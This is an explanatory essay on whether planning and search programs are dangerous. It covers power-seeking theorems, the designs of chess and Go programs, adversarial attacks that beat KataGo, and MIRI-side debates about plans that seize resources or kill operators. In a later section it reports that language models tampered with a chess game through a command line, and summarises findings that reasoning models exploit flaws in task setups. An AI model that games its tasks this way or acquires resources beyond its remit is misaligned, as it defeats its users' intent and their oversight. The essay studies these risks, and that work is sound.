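The theorem applies to shutdown only if the model includes shutdown as a state. The delivery problem has 48 states, and "off" isn't one of them. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything and follows an optimal policy. Its "most" gives equal weight to every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. The paper notes that designers usually try to choose good rewards instead of random ones.

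Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that the tendency to seek power can arise whenever a decision procedure is easy to redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter such as its goal. Classical planners are an example, since a user can change the goal and run the same program. A replaceable goal therefore doesn't make a planner safe.

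### Doubts about the theorems

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery. In the barrier example, too, the shortest plan would involve getting the permit if removing the barrier took four actions instead of one.

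Gallow then considers which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would be more likely to make. Gallow finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and keep more choices available for later, but finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the tendency to preserve desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

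None of the three tendencies matters much for the delivery planner. Each of its actions has only one outcome, so there is no randomness to reduce. No action in the model can change its goal. The planner stops when it reaches that goal, so choices that remain open afterwards have no value.

Other philosophers have questioned how much the formal results can establish. Thorstad raises five challenges to them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the idea that power is useful for many goals is at least partly true, but may not help much in predicting what agents will do.

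Turner has become one of the critics. In May 2023, he added a note to his online post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected mainly that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving these theorems because he mistakenly believed that trained systems maximise reward.

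Turner objects that a system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily pursue reward. This is a serious problem for applying the theorems to neural networks, but not to classical planners, because a planner searches for exactly the goal that the user wrote in the file. In this respect the theorems fit classical planners better than the systems people worry about. But they don't imply that the delivery planner will seek power, because its model contains no off state to avoid and no spare resources to take.

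### What a closed model prevents and what it costs

The online dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He argues that if someone listed every possible plan for curing cancer, most of the plans that worked would involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. On this view, the plans are dangerous even if the program that finds them never acts. The twelve shortest plans for the barrier problem are a small example.

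A commenter replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" and observed that the argument no longer worked. Another commenter gave much the same reason as the Utrecht essay, that the program can search only the game. This commenter added that a person with the same task would buy the chess program Stockfish rather than learn chess.

A closed model rules out this kind of shortcut, whether harmful or helpful. If the barrier is in place and the file contains neither the removal action nor the permit, a complete search will correctly report that no plan exists. A human dispatcher might phone the road authority, look for a ferry, or ask the customer to collect the packages at B. The planner can't suggest any of these, however much time it has, because nobody wrote them into the file.

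Leaving things out of the model can also make a plan more dangerous. The barrier may be there because the bridge behind it is unsafe. If the model has no fluent for the bridge's condition, the seven-step plan is still valid and the shortest, and it sends a loaded truck onto the bridge. A learned model might represent the bridge's condition, but it might also represent off switches, money and people who can be persuaded, and the planner could then use these in its plans.

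## Why did superhuman game programs stay inside the game?

Between 1997 and 2019, game programs came to learn more of what people had previously written by hand. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue searched with hand-written rules and a scoring formula that people had tuned. AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned its own scoring but still received the rules. Its successor MuZero learned a model of the game as well. MuZero still did nothing but choose moves when it played, just like Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which suggests that a hand-written model isn't the only thing that keeps a planner harmless.

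### Deep Blue

The standard way for a chess program to account for its opponent's replies is *minimax*. The program looks some moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two possible replies to each. Positive scores are good for White.

| White's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Value of the move |
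|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +9 | −2 |

Move B could lead to the best position in the table, but Black would not allow it, so the program plays A.

*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has found that A is worth +1. It turns to B and finds the reply that leads to −2. It can stop there, because B is worth at most −2 whatever the other reply leads to. If it had looked at the +9 reply first, it would have had to examine both.

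The order in which alpha-beta examines moves therefore matters. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking ahead three moves by each side leads to 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. With the best ordering, alpha-beta examines only about 86,000 of them. Chess programs try to get close to that ordering by running a shallow search first and using its results to order the moves for a deeper one.

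Few searches reach the end of the game, so the program needs a formula for scoring unfinished positions:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula that Stockfish, a champion chess program, uses to score positions. The formula's features include the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. People chose the features and set the weights, partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. The formula is accurate only when no captures or checks are pending, so the program first plays those out in a small extra search. Deep Blue had a very similar design.

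Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in their 1997 match. All of them were chess positions, because its search generated positions only by applying the rules of chess.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero replaces the hand-tuned formula with a neural network. The network takes a position *s* and outputs move probabilities **p**, which indicate how promising each move looks, and a value *v*, which estimates the result of the game.

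(**p**, v) = f(s)

The network starts with random settings and learns only from games that AlphaZero plays against itself:

1. Before each move, the program runs a search, which produces a probability π for each move.
2. At the end of the game, the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. A training step adjusts the network to make *v* closer to *z* and **p** closer to π.
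4. The program plays more games with the adjusted network.

Training reduces (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so copying it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

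The search method is *Monte Carlo tree search*. Minimax looks at every move unless it can prove the move irrelevant. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its effort on moves that look good. It runs hundreds of short simulations, each of which follows a path from the current position to one that the search hasn't yet examined. For every move *a* in every position on the way, the program stores the number of earlier visits N(a), the average value of the positions they led to Q(a), and the network's probability P(a). It then follows the move with the highest score under the *PUCT formula*. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a version of it for MuZero, whose search closely follows AlphaZero's:

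score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × C

Here N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. C is about 1.25 and rises slowly as N grows. Q(a) is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried so far.

Suppose a position has three moves and 100 visits so far, with values that run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win:

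| Move | Visits N(a) | Average value Q(a) | Probability P(a) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.088 | 0.688 |
| B | 25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.695 |
| C | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.418 | **0.718** |

The simulation follows C, although C has the worst average, because five visits are few for a move with a probability of 0.20. If the new position at the end of the path gets a value of 0.24, C's average falls to 0.29 and its visits rise to 6, which lowers its score to 0.650. The next simulation follows B. After about 800 simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits, which will probably be A.

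Silver and colleagues suggest why averaging suits a neural network better than minimax does. A network makes occasional large errors, which tend to cancel out in an average. Minimax selects extreme values, so the largest errors tend to affect the final choice of move.

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, at a fixed one minute per move. A longer evaluation followed a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move:

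| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Positions per second, AlphaZero | Positions per second, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | won 91.2% | 60,000 | 25 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% | not listed | not listed |

AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, when it searched only about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

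The same learning method worked for all three games, but each game needed its own network. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero learned its heuristic, but people still wrote its domain model, the rules of the game. Its search used these rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and tell when the game was over. The delivery planner's add and delete lists, preconditions and goal test do the same jobs.

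### MuZero

MuZero learns the domain model too. Its network has three parts:

- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the last 8 positions on a Go board or the last 32 images from a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

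To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once and the dynamics function three times. Monte Carlo tree search works much as before, with hidden states in place of board positions. During training, the program takes a recorded game, feeds five of its actual moves through the dynamics function, and adjusts all three parts at once to better match the rewards that followed, the later results, and the move probabilities that the search found.

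MuZero's training requires only that the hidden state support accurate predictions of reward, value and move probabilities. The state doesn't have to resemble the board, and it may leave out anything those predictions don't need. It also has no labels that a person can read, such as "truck at B" in the delivery planner's state.

MuZero's knowledge of the rules is also implicit. The program receives a list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the search, it depends on the network having learned that some moves never occur. The search can also continue past the end of the game, such as after checkmate, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value.

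This was enough to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceed it at Go. In Go, the learned model worked as well as the true rules even when searches lasted ten seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where it beat the best earlier system in 42. More search helped less in Atari, with gains levelling off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

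Programmers did not specify what MuZero's model could represent, so in principle it could have represented anything that helped predict the score. But its observations were board positions and screen images, which showed nothing of the computer, its power supply or the people in the laboratory. The computer was also switched on for every observation, so representing that fact would not have helped the model predict anything else.

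MuZero's developers did not write its model, but they decided what it could observe, what it could do and what counted as a reward. Changing the environment could have changed its behaviour. If a fault in one of the Atari games added a million points after an odd series of joystick movements, and MuZero came across it during training, it would learn to repeat those movements, because training rewards points from a fault exactly like points from good play. It would also learn to take an action outside the game if someone connected one to the program and that action raised the score often enough.

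### What grew and what stayed the same

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Chess | Chess, shogi and Go, trained separately | Chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games, trained separately |
| Rules used in the search | Hand-written | Hand-written | Learned |
| Scoring of positions | Hand-tuned | Learned | Learned |
| Possible outputs | Chess moves | Moves in the game | Moves in the game or joystick actions |
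| What the model covers | The board | The board | Whatever helps to predict play and score in that game |
| Training signal | None in the modern sense, since people tuned the formula | The result of the game and the search's move choices | The same, plus points in the Atari games |

Game programs became stronger, relied more on learning and could play more kinds of games, but their range of outputs hardly grew. In chess, AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, and the program removes the illegal ones. In Go, there are 362 possible moves, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing.

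The MIRI staff member attributed the safety of chess programs to their narrow outputs, which protect people whatever happens inside the network. The limited model and training signal also make a goal beyond chess unlikely. AlphaZero received no reward for effects outside the game and had no information from which to learn about them.

These safeguards differ in how easily they fail. A developer can widen the program's outputs in an afternoon by connecting it to other software. A network trained only on Go boards would probably just produce meaningless commands, but the connection could matter if the network had also learned about computers from other data.

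### Search inside the network

Programmers wrote the search procedure in AlphaZero and MuZero, and training produced the network that guides it. Some planning may also happen inside the network. If so, a program might plan even if its code contains no search procedure.

One hint is that networks can play very well without search. Ruoss and colleagues, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to imitate a strong chess engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as grandmaster strength without search. But strong play alone doesn't show whether a network is planning or using a very large stock of learned patterns.

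In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of one such network, from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's design. They switched off the engine's tree search so that the network alone chose the move. The network has 15 layers and stores separate numbers for each of the 64 squares. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White then checkmates with a rook.

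If the network looks ahead, the rook's destination should matter for its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues took the numbers the network computed for a single square in a slightly altered position and put them into its computation for the original position. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of the player's next move, the odds the network gave the right first move fell enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for squares unrelated to either move, even when they chose the most influential such square in each puzzle.

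They then found a component that seems to carry information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

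This is good evidence that look-ahead can arise from training without being programmed. The puzzles all reward look-ahead and the network solves them, so the result doesn't show how often it plans in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles and found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, though the seventh was only faintly readable. Cruz also found that the network considers alternatives, since disturbing the squares involved in one line of play often made it switch to another good line.

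The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In 45.6% of these failures, the right line ended in checkmate.

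The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but later layers shifted towards safer moves. "Safe" here means things like keeping the king protected, not safety for people. Most of the missed solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7% of the missed puzzles. Training therefore gave the network habits as well as a search for the best move, and these habits can override the search.

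These studies found only chess-related concepts inside the network. This is only weak evidence that the network contains nothing else, because their methods were designed to detect future moves and other chess concepts and would miss anything different. The better reason to expect nothing else is that the network was trained only on chess positions.

### Superhuman play with blind spots

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo.

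Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo's network in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking the network into passing too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

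Their next attacker found a weakness that was much harder to remove. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

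KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this and other defences against newly trained attackers. In the table, "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
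|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

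The defended versions did well against attackers they had already faced. The new attackers won mostly with variations on the same ring that a human player would find nearly identical. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level Go program with a different kind of network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistakes they share.

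More search reduced the attacker's success, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on expensive home hardware. The additional search covered more Go positions, but the same faulty network evaluated them.

The attackers show how far an optimiser will go within its permitted actions. Few people would call winning by a premature pass good Go, but it counted as a win, so training reinforced it. Every move was still legal, because the attackers could only place a stone or pass. Training will find loopholes that the available actions can reach, and for these programs all of those loopholes were within the game.

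### Language models at the chessboard

In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave language models a much wider set of actions. Fortune (2025) reported that Palisade instructed several models to win a game of chess against Stockfish. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run other commands on the computer. Many tampered with the game or got outside help instead of just playing, and OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to do so.

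Stockfish was far better at chess than its opponents, but it could only output moves. The language models were too weak to have much chance of winning by fair play, and they had another way to win. In the delivery problem, the planner removed the barrier only after someone had added that action to its model. Nobody had to specify such an action for the language models, because they had learned about computers and files from their training text and could use that knowledge through the command line.

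Accepting only legal chess moves from the models would have prevented the tampering, however they were trained. We can't tell from the experiment how much each of the other differences mattered, because language models differ from Stockfish in their outputs, knowledge and training all at once.

Later work points to training as one cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found models from all the leading AI companies that exploit flaws in how a task is set up. This behaviour increased substantially when developers taught models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. It also increased when models reasoned for longer. The study could not determine whether models were repeating tricks that had earned rewards in training or had learned a more general style of reasoning that leads to such tricks. In most of the test environments,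 at least one model rarely exploited the flaw, so the presence of a flaw alone doesn't determine whether a model will exploit it.

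## Is strong search dangerous in itself?

The language models that tampered with their chess games were far weaker at chess than Stockfish, which only plays moves. This counts against the view that a program becomes dangerous once its search is strong enough. Several people at MIRI, who hold a version of this view, argue that the danger of advanced AI lies in the plans that achieve very difficult aims, and that the kind of program that finds them matters little. If they are right, classical planners may be harmless only because their search is weak or their tasks are easy, and faster computers could make them dangerous.

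### The time machine and the random plan

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this question in September 2021. Yudkowsky described a thought experiment about a faulty time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but if instructions for building microscopic machines that kill the programmers would lead to the most paperclips, it will output those instructions. In Yudkowsky's view, the danger doesn't depend on the details of the search that finds the instructions, because it is a fact about the world that they lead to more paperclips.

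The idea came from an unpublished story of his in which time travel has to be self-consistent. The time machine's builders die because they would otherwise have prevented the journey.

The time machine is much stronger than a classical planner, but it also picks outputs by what really happens, rather than by what happens in a model. Even with only the delivery planner's sixteen actions, it could send the truck back to A at an odd moment because the truck would then block the car of someone on the way to close a paperclip factory. The delivery planner can't do this however fast it runs, because its file contains neither the car nor the factory.

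In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all those, written in some formal language, that would achieve an extremely hard aim, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Shorter plans are more likely to be drawn. Bensinger expects that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. An aim that hard usually requires knowledge and technology that are also enough for many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it collects resources and removes threats along the way. People's bodies, food and air are usable material, and people might build a rival AI. He grants that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not.

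In his side of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth argues that harmless plans would be rare. Gathering resources to pursue an aim is a strategy that is simple to describe, but human values take a lot of information to specify. A search for plans that work will therefore find many that ignore human values before it finds one that respects them.

### The premises

The argument depends on five premises:

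1. The aim is so hard that only elaborate plans achieve it.
2. The available actions can affect people, money and machines in the real world.
3. Most plans that achieve the aim take resources from people or stop them from interfering.
4. The method of choosing a plan does not reliably favour the harmless ones.
5. Somebody or something carries out the plan, or merely reading it does harm.

None of them mentions an agent that wants anything, and Bensinger thought it was a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness.

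Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, moderated the 2021 debate and argued that a plan could be worrying no matter who wrote it. Suppose a plan for founding a company makes the company's owner rich and famous almost every time anyone tries it. Competitors and setbacks will differ each time, so the plan must include ways to notice obstacles and get around them. People who try to stop the plan are obstacles too. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog. The laser's designers want it to correct for fog, but not for their own attempts to switch it off or point it elsewhere.

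The delivery plan, a fixed list of six steps, has nothing of this kind.

### Planning for imaginary situations

Ngo replied that a program can produce such plans without pursuing anything itself. A system could take a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, and output a plan that would achieve the goal if someone carried it out there. The system wouldn't be trying to bring about anything in its actual situation. Ngo distinguished between working out how to reach a goal and using that skill to choose one's own actions.

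Classical planners fit his description. The delivery planner returns the same six steps whether A, B and C are real towns or places a student made up for an exercise.

Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce one, since a system trained on imaginary situations might not end up with goals limited to those situations. He also worried that a plan that would corrupt or kill its readers in an imaginary situation could do the same to the real people reading it. His main objection was that anyone could describe the actual world to the system as if it were imaginary, which would make it as dangerous as any agent with no change to its internals. He called the system "only one line of outer shell command away" from being such an agent, much as Tallinn had argued about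 tool AI.

People already describe the real world to classical planners. A logistics firm, for example, enters its actual roads and trucks. True facts alone don't make these planners dangerous, because the description still leaves out most of what a harmful plan would use. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had in mind a system that could take in the whole situation, including its operators.

Ngo then suggested training a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem itself and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, or limiting its output to a brief outline. Yudkowsky answered that if a system designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators, it will kill them. He thought a short output wouldn't help either. He could write a perfectly safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but it wouldn't provide a plan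 for doing so. He argued that the danger depends on how much work it takes to find a plan that succeeds, because that work involves predicting a complicated world in detail.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky two months later, the researcher Rohin Shah agreed that plans with very large effects require reasoning about consequences. But he thought a system that only states its plans would have to be more intelligent than one that carries them out to threaten human survival, because its plans would have to be too complicated for the people following them to notice what they would lead to. He also thought reasoning about consequences is frightening only if it is aimed at a bad goal. Yudkowsky replied that a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous even if humans carry it out, and that a system whose plans are too weak for that is practically useless.

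A logistics planner is safe and more useful than a rock, but Yudkowsky's standard of usefulness was much higher. He wanted a system that could prevent other people's AI from destroying the world.

Soares also raised a practical difficulty with systems that only state plans. In the delivery problem, each action has exactly one outcome, so the planner can write down the whole plan in advance. If each of 100 actions could turn out in two ways, a complete plan would need up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, branches. So a plan for something hard in the real world would probably have to include a program that makes decisions along the way, or someone would have to keep asking the planner for the next step. Either way, people would have to ensure the safety of a system that responds to events as they happen. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, if an enormous amount of fast trial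 and error could find one.

### From chess to the galaxy

In a comment on Wentworth's argument, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with a chess game, the first in a list of substitutions. The rest of the argument's wording stays the same for each one.

| Aim | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly fails |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely fails |
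| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open question |
| Cure cancer | Open question |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open question |
| Take over the USA | Open question |
| Solve the alignment problem (getting advanced AI to do what people intend) | Open question |
| Take over the galaxy | Works, for the sake of argument |

Since the argument fails for chess, it can't show that a plan to cure cancer is dangerous without some further fact about cancer. People need a lot of initiative and persistence to do medical research, but systems with less agency than a human might still beat them at cancer research. Ngo observed that chess programs beat people so easily because human brains are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, and that weakness might also limit people in cancer research.

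Another commenter proposed that whether a system can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, while the Riemann hypothesis is hard but still isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves constant contact with the world, so it would probably take a dangerous system. If we treat risk as difficulty multiplied by entanglement with the world, a task with no entanglement has zero risk, however hard it is.

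The criterion ranks cases by difficulty but doesn't set a threshold for danger. One reply asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty, rather than at half or ten times as much. Someone else tried to find a case definitely above the threshold. A program could perhaps build a billion-dollar company just by trading shares very well. But if the company has to sell a real product against established competitors, the program must learn to outwit them, and learning to outwit people in general would then be a small further step.

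Entanglement can also be hard to judge from a task's name. A poem is only text, but people decide whether it is as good as Shakespeare's. It might be easier for a program to persuade readers to praise a mediocre poem than to write a great one.

One commenter argued, much like Omohundro, that even chess is unsafe for an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, because it might drug the grandmaster it is playing. Ngo replied that he was asking what a system people can actually build could do safely, and that everyone already agreed an arbitrarily powerful one would be dangerous. But he conceded too much, because making a chess program more powerful doesn't add drugging an opponent to the actions it can plan with.

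### Unlimited computing power

When Ngo asked what it means to "crank up" an AI, Yudkowsky said it means raising the limits on its loops and running it on more processors. This is possible with MuZero, which can search deeper than it did in training, but he thought it was not possible with the language model GPT-3. He expected the system that kills people to be one that becomes more dangerous when it is cranked up. Classical planners can be cranked up too, which raises the question of what happens when this is taken as far as possible.

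Suppose the delivery planner searches outwards from the initial state, first through every state it can reach with one action, then with two, and so on. Within five actions it reaches 24 of the 48 states, and none of them has both packages at C. With a sixth action it reaches one that does. This proves that the shortest plan has six actions, and the planner stops. If it continued, it would find no new states after the 48th.

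In larger problems, unlimited computing power would improve the plan without adding new kinds of steps. A planner could find the best way to deliver 100 packages with 10 trucks, but every step would still be driving, loading or unloading. Bylander's proof that planning is PSPACE-complete explains why real planners often miss the best plan, but not why they are harmless.

The result changes when the planner has more actions to choose from. Suppose it minimises time. Driving from A to B takes 10 minutes, driving from B to C takes 30, and each loading or unloading takes 1, so the six-step plan takes 44 minutes. The programmer then adds three actions: lowering the bollards at the edge of a market square next to B (2 minutes), driving from B into the square (5 minutes), and driving from the square to C (5 minutes). The square is full of shoppers, but the file has no fluent for them, so the planner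 chooses the route through the square, which cuts the plan to 26 minutes.

| Longest plan the program considers | Sixteen actions in the file | Nineteen actions in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | No plan | No plan |
| 7 steps | By road, 44 minutes | By road, 44 minutes |
| 8 steps | By road, 44 minutes | **Through the square, 26 minutes** |
| No limit | By road, 44 minutes | **Through the square, 26 minutes** |

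With nineteen actions, weak search protects the shoppers because the plan through the square has eight steps, and a program that stops at seven never finds it. If the program has only sixteen actions, the shoppers are safe however long it searches.

More search can also make a plan safer. If lowering the bollards took 25 minutes, the route through the square would take 35 minutes and the road would still take 30. A program that stops at the first workable plan might choose the square, while a more thorough one would find the road. So stronger search leads to a harmful plan only if the available actions allow it *and* the program scores it above the alternatives. In this example, a 20-minute penalty for entering the square would keep even an unlimited search on the road.

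### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how an AI might solve a mathematical problem of this kind, and neither thought such an AI would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky could imagine a "shallow" system proving the ABC conjecture, another famous problem in number theory, by learning huge numbers of proof patterns from practice against itself and combining them with a very deep search. Ngo had in mind a system that understands mathematics better than any human but perhaps understands nothing else, or only some other sciences.

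Yudkowsky thought scientific research was more dangerous than theorem proving. A scientist has to model the real world and plan experiments in it, and people have to judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. But he also warned that a system that learns one ability tends to gain others it wasn't trained for. For example, a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones.

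On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the general-purpose AI system made by his employer, Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found every step valid. The proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. At two minutes a page, it would take one person about four years of full-time reading. TechSpot, in *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), called it unreadable to humans.

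This supports Ngo's guess that the argument would fail for this item on his list. A system that is very good at mathematics has now helped solve the problem without a catastrophe. Anyone who believed that extreme difficulty alone makes a solution dangerous has to explain why this one is harmless.

The proof was harmless largely because a proof differs from a plan. A Lean proof can't take anyone's money, and once the checkers have confirmed that it is valid, there is nothing else about it to worry about. Even if a computer could confirm that a 250,000-page plan for curing cancer would work, the check wouldn't cover the plan's side effects unless someone had defined those too. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction, so the harmless proof isn't evidence against his view.

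Claude, the system that found the proof, fits his warning about red and blue cars better than it fits Ngo's picture of a specialist, because it can also write software, discuss politics and work on a computer by itself. It found the proof before any specialised mathematical program did. Ngo had hoped that the first systems to do outstanding research would be much better at science than at gaining power. The proof doesn't settle whether Claude has that profile, because proving a theorem doesn't require gaining power.

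The case is also a poor test of what a machine would do alone. Alpöge described himself as "working with Claude", and we can't tell from the finished proof how far he directed the search. Williams asked whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It is striking evidence of ability, but little evidence of what Claude would do in a task where taking resources helped.

The criterion from the comment thread needs correcting, because an isolated task can still be given to a system with wide access. To judge entanglement, we have to look at what the system can do while it works, as well as what the task is about. Chess is at least as isolated from the world as number theory, but Palisade's language models had a command line and used it to tamper with the game. A general system working on a proof might likewise look for a fault in the checking program, or try to get more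 computing power than its users had given it. Running several independent checkers guards against a false proof, but not against a system that takes more computing power.

### How plans are selected

Strong search isn't enough to make a planner dangerous, since the delivery planner stays harmless with unlimited computing power. The range of available actions matters more, because a search can find a harmful plan only if those actions make one possible. This explains why classical planners and chess programs are safe, but a wide range of actions doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous. People can act in far more ways than any planner, and some are very good at planning, yet most human plans for curing cancer don't involve killing anyone.

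MIRI's essay answers that people's plans look safe because they are weak or because they come from human brains, which share many values and habits of thought. Bensinger expects AI systems to produce plans more like random draws than like the work of a civilisation of human geniuses, although he admits that neither is a good approximation. This premise is about how plans are selected, and once the system can act widely in the world, the argument depends on it more than on any other premise.

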